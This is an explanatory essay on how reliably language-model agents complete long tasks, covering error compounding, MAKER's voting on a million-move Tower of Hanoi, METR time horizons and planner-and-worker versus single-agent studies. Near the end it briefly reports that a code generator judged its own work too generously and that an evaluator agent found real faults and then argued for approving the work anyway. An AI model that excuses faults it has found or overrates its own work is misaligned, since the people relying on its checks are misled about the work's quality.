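Like the robot with its 100 steps, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes H steps with probability p^H, provided that errors are independent and it never corrects one. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, H is the half-life from the earlier example, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes H ten times longer. When p is close to 1, H is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles H. If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, progress seems to slow when measured by accuracy alone, but H doubles each time.

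Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, this time allowing it to reason in writing first. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540. Their accuracies per step would then be 99.99% and 99.81%, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points, yet GPT-5's list was 18 times longer. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

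### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes constant accuracy, but in the tests with many turns, accuracy fell as the task went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Part of the decline in accuracy came from length alone. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no such problem. But the more errors the researchers put into the history, the worse the models did at turn 100, including the largest ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely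 way, so a history full of mistakes may make further mistakes more likely.

Switching on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode removed the effect, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the right result rather than the most likely continuation. Another is that they worked on each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Prompting the Gemma3 models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, because the checks used up space in the conversation and contained errors.

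Deleting all but the last few turns also let a Gemma3 model keep going for longer. Dividing a task among fresh copies of a model should have a similar benefit, since no copy sees the others' mistakes. This benefit is a good reason to decompose a task, but it doesn't require a high-level plan, and it is smaller for a model that already ignores its old mistakes. Removing history works best when the latest state contains everything the model needs, as a running total does. In most real projects, some of the deleted information would matter later.

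Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that something like it played a part in roughly 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. They note that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks. An agent may also repeat a bad search because it cannot come up with a better one, rather than because of self-conditioning.

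### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used fresh copies of a model for each move. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. Meyerson and colleagues report that leading models that wrote out the whole solution themselves had managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) before their success rate fell to zero.

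MAKER calls a language model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting positions, which go into the next prompt. The prompt includes no other history, so a long task doesn't make any single call harder. In tests before the full run, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

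That alone would not have been enough. GPT-4.1 mini, the fairly small model used, has no reasoning mode and made about one error per 1,000 moves, which would have meant about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. MAKER therefore asks the model for each move several times and accepts an answer only once it has k more votes than any other.

To see how well this works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new series ends with the wrong answer k ahead. Because the original has k more right votes than wrong ones, it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This is true of every such series, so the right answer wins with probability

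p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Now suppose the model is right 99% of the time, which is worse than GPT-4.1 mini actually was. The formula then gives the following for 1,048,575 moves:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision per move | Expected wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0% |
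| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead, k, by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. With k = 5, the system could complete a task 99 times longer than with k = 4 at the same 99% reliability, using only about a quarter more votes per move. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 in the actual run. At one error per 1,000 moves, this gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run if errors are independent.

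Voting of this kind needs small pieces. If each call had to produce 100 moves, a model with 99% accuracy per move would get all of them right only 37% of the time, so the system would need many more attempts to get enough matching answers. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, ten-move pieces would cost about 9% more than single moves, 100-move pieces 2.7 times as much, and 1,000-move pieces about 23,000 times as much. At this accuracy, splitting the task into single moves is therefore unnecessary, but very large pieces are impractical.

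### When voting fails

If a model's most likely answer is wrong on even one move, more votes make that mistake more certain. In a test on 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong on both of two attempts, which suggested that its errors were nearly independent. In the full run, however, a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

MAKER reduces this risk by rejecting any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, then asking again. It limits length because a confused model tends to write at length, and the error rate rose to about 10% in replies longer than roughly 700 tokens. Such replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much. The greater benefit was that fewer moves had their first two votes both wrong. Repairing badly formatted answers instead, as many developers do, left more of these double errors.

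Sinha and colleagues had found that voting barely helped on the running total, which is probably compatible with MAKER's result. In one of their tests, a Gemma3 model had to add two words per turn without reasoning. It could hardly do this, so the right answer could not win a majority. Voting still helped very little with one word per turn, perhaps because all the votes came from the same error-filled conversation, whereas each MAKER call is given only the current state.

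### What MAKER was given

In MAKER, which is sometimes cited as a success for decomposition, the researchers supplied the most important parts themselves. They made each move one step and wrote into every prompt a strategy that works for any even number of disks. Each call picks one primitive action from the current state, and no high-level planner chooses subgoals, so MAKER is a flat agent that corrects its errors. It doesn't use the abstraction that lets a hierarchical planner solve the same puzzle with so little computation.

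Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test execution because every move has one known correct answer. In most other work, good answers may differ. Two programmers can fix the same bug with different code, so a system that counts identical answers would find no winner. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that judge can also make mistakes.

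They also tried a version in which agents split a problem in two, vote on the best split and repeat until the pieces are small enough. They call its results on multiplying large numbers promising. But multiplication has a well-known decomposition, and they leave open whether there are important problems that can't feasibly be broken into such small steps.

Still, MAKER used a cheaper model with voting to complete a million steps without error, which would be hard to match with a better model alone. GPT-5 would average more than 100 errors over that many steps if it kept the error rate implied by its running totals.

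### How long a task can a model complete by itself?

Most real tasks come without a strategy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how long a task a model can complete when it also has to decide what to do. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR runs a model on many software tasks and fits a curve to its success rate against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. Because the horizon is measured in human working time, a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much sooner.

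The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, except for the last two. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* the reported one for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (early version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
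| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | – |

From 2023 to the start of 2026, the horizon doubled about every 131 days. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the model solved most of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could no longer set an upper limit on what the model could do.

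In November, METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. But models did worse when a task required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

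The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if the human times were systematically wrong.

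Success on test tasks may also be a poor predictor of success in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap is presumably because real work is messier than test tasks and its results are harder to check.

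### Can a constant failure rate explain the horizons?

Toby Ord's proposal of a constant failure rate offers a simple reading of these data. With length measured in human time, a model's success rate on a task of length t is then

2^(−t/T)

where T is its time horizon. Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes, would complete a task twice that long 25% of the time. It would reach 80% success on tasks of 103 minutes and 99% on tasks of less than five minutes. On this reading, a model becomes able to do longer tasks simply by failing less often per minute, and subtasks with checks and retries should help it a great deal.

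The data don't fit a constant failure rate very well. At a constant rate, a model with a half-life of 30 minutes would succeed 95% of the time on a two-minute task but only 50% of the time on a half-hour one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks became only slightly harder for them between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

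A constant rate also implies that the success curve has the same shape for every model and only stretches as models improve. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a trend in how steeply the curve falls, which would contradict this. But the trend is noisy, and across companies it became statistically significant only with the Opus 4.5 result.

The time a task takes a person is a poor substitute for the number of steps in it. A task may take half an hour because it involves a lot of typing or because it depends on one difficult idea. Splitting the work and voting on the parts could make the typing more reliable but would do little for the idea. Failure rates may also change during a task. Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, would raise the rate as the task goes on, while an agent that has got past the hardest part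 may fail less often afterwards. As Zhao objected, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can hide either pattern. METR's curves alone therefore can't show how much a model would gain from having its work divided into parts.

### Better models or an imposed hierarchy?

Most of the growth in METR's horizons seems to come from the models. METR runs each model in an agent set-up, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that most models used the same one, with about eight attempts per task. In January 2026, METR moved to new evaluation software and compared the two versions on its original tasks:

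| Model | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Changing the set-up altered a model's horizon by at most a factor of about 1.5, and not always in the same direction. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 4.5 in the new set-up made the horizon 45 times longer without any redesign of the agent. These results don't test hierarchy, though, because METR did not run the same models with and without a separate planner.

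The models may also have learned to plan in levels. A model that reasons in writing can list the stages of a job before it starts and return to the list later, without any change in the set-up. Without written reasoning, even a recent model manages far less. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts the model's time horizon at about 19 minutes when it has to answer immediately, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. This rough estimate assumes that the model would fail a set of hypothetical longer tasks, and it rises to 150 minutes without that assumption. The tasks also differ from METR's, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the horizons above.

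In principle, imposed error correction could match much of this progress. The formula for constant accuracy implies that a horizon 45 times longer requires an error rate 45 times lower. For a model that is right 99% of the time, voting with a lead of two reduces errors 98-fold and roughly doubles the number of model calls. But voting works only when the steps are already defined and the system can compare answers to them. The weaknesses METR found in the newest models concern choices made before any such steps exist. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. If a model like this also draws up a flawed plan, voting on each step will make it carry out the plan more reliably but won't fix the plan.

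## Do planner-and-worker agents outperform single agents?

In many recent systems, one agent writes the plan and others carry it out. The simplest alternative is a loop called ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), in which the model writes a thought, takes one action, such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats until it marks the task as finished. This is a flat agent, although it may do some planning in its written thoughts. In a second design, the model first writes a plan that stays in the prompt while the same loop runs, but the agent can depart from it.

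In the third design, an orchestrator divides the task, hands the parts to worker agents and combines their results. To analyse a company, it might assign the accounts to one worker and the news to another. Each worker runs its own loop of acting and observing.

A planner-and-worker team has a separate level for planning, but it also differs from a single agent in other ways. The workers can run in parallel, each starts with a fresh context that doesn't contain the others' mistakes, and the planner can check work it didn't do itself. Any of these differences could explain why a team does better, so better performance alone doesn't show that hierarchical planning helps.

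### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The revised study covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, all with the same tools and task instructions. In one kind of team, an orchestrator directed three workers. In another, three independent agents had no contact, and the system simply joined their answers together. The third kind consisted of three equal agents that debated, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with messages between workers. Average success rates for three of the five designs were:

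| Task | Single agent | Orchestrator and workers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

On financial analysis, the orchestrated team did 80.8% better than the single agent in relative terms. On the crafting tasks, which require sequential planning, all four kinds of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, using a team made almost no difference (−0.3%).

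Financial questions are easy to divide. One worker can read regulatory news while a second searches company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent tends to explore these one after another, and none of them deeply. But the independent agents, which had no orchestrator, achieved about 70% of the orchestrated team's gain, so most of the benefit came from parallel work, or just from more work. The three debating agents scored 61%, so an orchestrator added little over a discussion among equals.

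The crafting tasks can't be usefully split among workers. A single agent can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. The orchestrator assigned one worker to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own worker, since looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent could see the inventory. These losses are good evidence against dividing a short task, but they don't show what would happen on a long one.

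### What happens when agents share a budget

Kim and colleagues attribute such losses to how a team divides a fixed budget. If the budget is 4,800 tokens, a single agent can use all of them on the task, while an orchestrator and three workers have 1,200 each. If each of the four uses 500 tokens to read and write messages, the team has 2,800 left for the task. This may be enough if each worker needs to think only about its own part. In the crafting tasks, however, every worker has to track the same recipe and inventory, so the team uses tokens repeating the same reasoning.

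Messages also multiply as a team grows. The single agents took 7.2 turns per task on average and the orchestrated teams 27.7. For n agents, Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little of the budget left to reason well. When they tried teams of up to nine, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

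The budgets were probably not equal, although the researchers describe them as matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. A single agent could take at most ten rounds of acting, while three workers with three rounds each in up to five cycles could take 45. The orchestrated teams also had almost the same overall success rate as the single agents but less than a third as many successes per token, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. The teams' gains are therefore less impressive, and their losses are stronger evidence against them.

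### Should a good agent work alone?

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents usually did harm once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This figure comes from a statistical model, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 · z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the single agent's success rate exceeds the average. The effect turns negative at z = 0.17, or about 45% success. A limit of this kind makes sense, because an agent that already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points, while coordinating a team costs as much as ever. The rule held for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks.

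The exact threshold is much less certain. The 0.040 could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155, which puts the turning point anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The effect was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The baseline term remained significant, but it shows only that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents. There are also clear exceptions. Single agents succeeded 63% of the time on office work, yet debating agents reached 66%. On command-line tasks, single agents succeeded only 34% of the time, and adding an orchestrator made the results worse.

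Results from three newer models better fit the general idea that teams help most when the single agent has more room to improve. On web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The statistical model had correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the held-out combinations in the main data, but for all three newer models it wrongly predicted that the hybrid of orchestrator and peer messages would do best.

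### How much does an outside check help?

Kim and colleagues report that teams without coordination amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked the workers' results. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in the agents' records. Judging by overall success rates, uncoordinated teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and orchestrated teams failed about as often as single agents. The amplification measure also had no clear relationship with success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

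An analysis of error types is better evidence that checking helps. Agents left out a fact or detail they had already established in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently, but in only 8.3% with an orchestrator. However, checking can also introduce errors. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents caused errors in 12.4% of cases in the hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in teams with only an orchestrator.

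The researchers also mixed strong and weak models on web research, which gives some idea of where ability matters most:

| Model family | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% |
| Google | 18% | 23% |

The differences are small, but in all three families, putting the stronger model among the workers gave better results. On these tasks, a better high-level plan evidently could not make up for weaker execution.

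### Agents that abandon their plans

This study can't isolate the effect of planning because its teams differ from a single agent in so many ways. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. It tests three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on four benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web and WebArena require agents to use websites, and SWE-bench Verified requires them to fix bugs in real software.

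The researchers first gave agents a plan in the prompt and checked whether they carried out its steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. The agents did so in only 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, depending on the model and benchmark, and in 42% to 68% of runs on WebArena. They followed longer plans less often. With Qwen on ALFWorld, agents followed 36.5% of plans with four or five steps, 9.5% of those with six or seven, and 1.2% of those with eight to ten. The three models followed hierarchical plans on ALFWorld at rates of only 11%, 5% and 1%.

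These figures are approximate, because two people who judged 100 of the runs agreed only 71% of the time about whether the agent had followed its plan. Leaving a plan isn't always a mistake, since the agent may have learned something that wasn't known when the plan was made.

### Making the agent follow its plan

Oota and colleagues then built four programs that each enforce one kind of plan. The first carries out a fixed list of steps. The second can revise the rest of the list after every step. The third is a hierarchy, in which an orchestrator divides the task into subgoals and smaller subtasks and passes them to workers. The fourth is a search, which writes up to four alternative plans, tries each from a fresh start and lets a judge choose the best outcome. The judge is a language model that doesn't know which attempts succeeded. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were:

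| Benchmark | Flat | Plan in prompt | Fixed list | Revised list | Hierarchy | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 36.2% | 39.1% | 54.0% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 73.6% |
| Mind2Web | 5.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% | 23.6% | 30.7% | 26.8% | 35.4% | 30.2% |
| WebArena | 36.8% | 37.1% | 34.2% | 35.6% | 43.7% | 48.8% |

Putting a plan in the prompt changed success by no more than three points on any benchmark. On ALFWorld, enforcing a hierarchical plan raised success by almost 33 points over a plan in the prompt, but enforcing a plain list that the agent could revise raised it by 22, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't need a hierarchy. The remaining ten points, and the hierarchical plan's leads of eight or nine points over the list on SWE-bench and WebArena, are a better estimate of what the hierarchy added.

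Hierarchy was the best pattern for all three models on SWE-bench. On the other three benchmarks, search was the best of the enforced patterns for DeepSeek and Qwen. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek and Qwen did worse with hierarchy than as flat agents, and Gemma did best with a fixed list.

Hierarchy was DeepSeek's best pattern on SWE-bench, even though its plans averaged almost 14 pieces and the agent completed only about two before its budget ran out. Following the plan to the end therefore can't fully explain hierarchy's success. The first few pieces may have covered most of the work needed, or thinking about the problem in parts may have helped by itself.

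### Longer tasks and extra attempts

Oota and colleagues also grouped tasks by length. On the shortest ALFWorld tasks, several methods did about equally well. As tasks got longer, the flat agents' success fell steeply, with or without a plan in the prompt, while hierarchy and search held up much better, especially with DeepSeek and Qwen. The pattern on WebArena was similar. On Mind2Web, all methods got worse as tasks grew.

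The widening gap on ALFWorld and WebArena supports hierarchical planning, but none of these tasks is very long. In the hardest ALFWorld category, an expert needs fewer than nine steps on average, and the agents could take at most 24. On SWE-bench, only 45 of the 500 bugs would take a person more than an hour to fix, while METR's time horizons for the latest models are many hours long.

The cap of 24 steps also doesn't make the comparison equal, since hierarchy and search generally used more tokens and more calls to the model than the other methods. For search, which made 3.35 attempts per task on average, Oota and colleagues added a fair rival, a flat agent that makes three attempts and has the same judge choose among them. They didn't match hierarchy's budget in this way, but the same flat runs give a rough comparison:

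| Benchmark and model | Flat, one attempt | Flat, best of three by judge | Hierarchy, one attempt | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5% | 66.4% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9% | 30.4% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5% | 45.2% | 53.7% | 58.0% |
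| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2% | 38.6% | 39.5% | 57.7% |

When the flat agent gets three attempts, hierarchy's lead over it with Qwen shrinks from 15 points to under three on SWE-bench and from six points to one on WebArena. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, a lead of more than 30 points remains, so extra attempts can't explain all of hierarchy's advantage. Search loses its advantage over the flat agent on SWE-bench but keeps a large one on WebArena and ALFWorld.

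### How detailed should a plan be?

The models in Oota and colleagues' study couldn't reliably choose the best kind of plan for each task. Their choices worked no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, letting the model choose gave a 72% success rate, compared with 92% for always using search.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, trained a planner to decide how much detail a plan needs. Their method, AdaPlan-H, writes a coarse plan for the whole task and can then add one or two versions with more detail. A single agent receives all the versions in its prompt, but nothing forces it to follow them.

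To create training examples, GPT-4o wrote five plans for each task, each with three levels of detail. The researchers had an agent attempt the task using only the first level, then the first two, then all three. They kept the plan that earned the highest average reward, preferring fewer levels where possible. The planner, a small Llama model, learned to imitate these plans and then trained on pairs of better and worse ones.

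Another small Llama model, acting as the worker, completed 19% of new ALFWorld tasks without a plan and 59% with plans from AdaPlan-H. An earlier method that trains a planner to write single-level plans had already reached 52%, so most of the improvement came from training the planner rather than from using multiple levels. When GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a planner, wrote plans for a Qwen agent, success fell from 75% to 54%. General-purpose planners similarly failed to help some robots.

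Tan and colleagues also trained planners that always used the same number of levels. They tested them on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments that awards partial credit:

| Plan | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new tasks | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 25.7% | 23.9% | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| Two levels | 52.9% | 38.1% | 50.1% | 52.6% |
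| Three levels | 50.0% | 50.8% | 62.6% | 56.0% |
| Adaptive | 54.3% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 55.3% |

Choosing the depth for each task worked best on ALFWorld, but always using three levels worked better on ScienceWorld. The one-level plans are the coarsest versions, so the table partly measures the value of detail rather than of hierarchy. In a further test, giving the agent only the most detailed version lowered its score by four to five points on three of the four sets of tasks and raised it by about one point on the fourth. Keeping the coarse plan in view therefore seems to help a little.

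### What developers report from much longer projects

For projects that take hours or days, most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own systems, without controlled comparisons. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in January 2026 that agents with equal status stalled on shared projects, while a system of planners and workers finished large ones. In Kim and colleagues' small teams, by contrast, debating agents did about as well as orchestrated ones. The need for a planner to assign work may grow with the size of the team. If so, hierarchy would help coordinate many agents, but this wouldn't show that a single agent needs it to plan far ahead.

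An engineer at Anthropic gave a more detailed account of building whole applications with Claude models. Much of the work went into the harness, the software around a model that runs its loop, tools and memory. It is an open problem how much of the ability to finish long tasks lies in the model and how much in the harness, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents. The engineer's account is relevant to this problem because the models changed during the work.

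The harness had three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator wrote the code one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, and sent the work back if it fell short. The engineer told the planner to leave out technical details, because a mistake in them could spread through everything that followed.

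In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a program for making simple video games. Working alone, it produced an editor that looked plausible, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. With the harness, the planner wrote a specification of 16 features over ten sprints, and the resulting game was playable, though it still had faults. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. Comparing two runs with such different costs can't show how much the plan contributed, or whether the single agent would have succeeded with more attempts.

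The engineer's later changes are more informative, because they removed parts of the harness as the models improved:

| Part of the harness | Problem it addressed | What happened with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a fresh agent with written notes | Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish as its context filled up | Unnecessary with Opus 4.5 |
| Dividing the build into sprints | The model lost track of long jobs | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
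| Planner | The generator attempted too little | Kept |
| Evaluator | The generator was too generous about its own work | Kept, but only for a check at the end |

Newer models made fresh context and decomposition unnecessary, although these were the two parts that most directly address a long horizon. The planner remained useful because it made the goal more ambitious, not because it made a distant goal easier to reach. Without it, the generator started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features.

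The evaluator continued to help when a task was close to the limit of what the model could do alone, but wasn't worth the cost on easier tasks. Separating it from the generator didn't by itself make its judgments reasonable. In early runs it found real faults, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway, and the engineer had to revise its instructions several times. Still, the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. This benefit depends on having a second agent, which doesn't need to do any planning.
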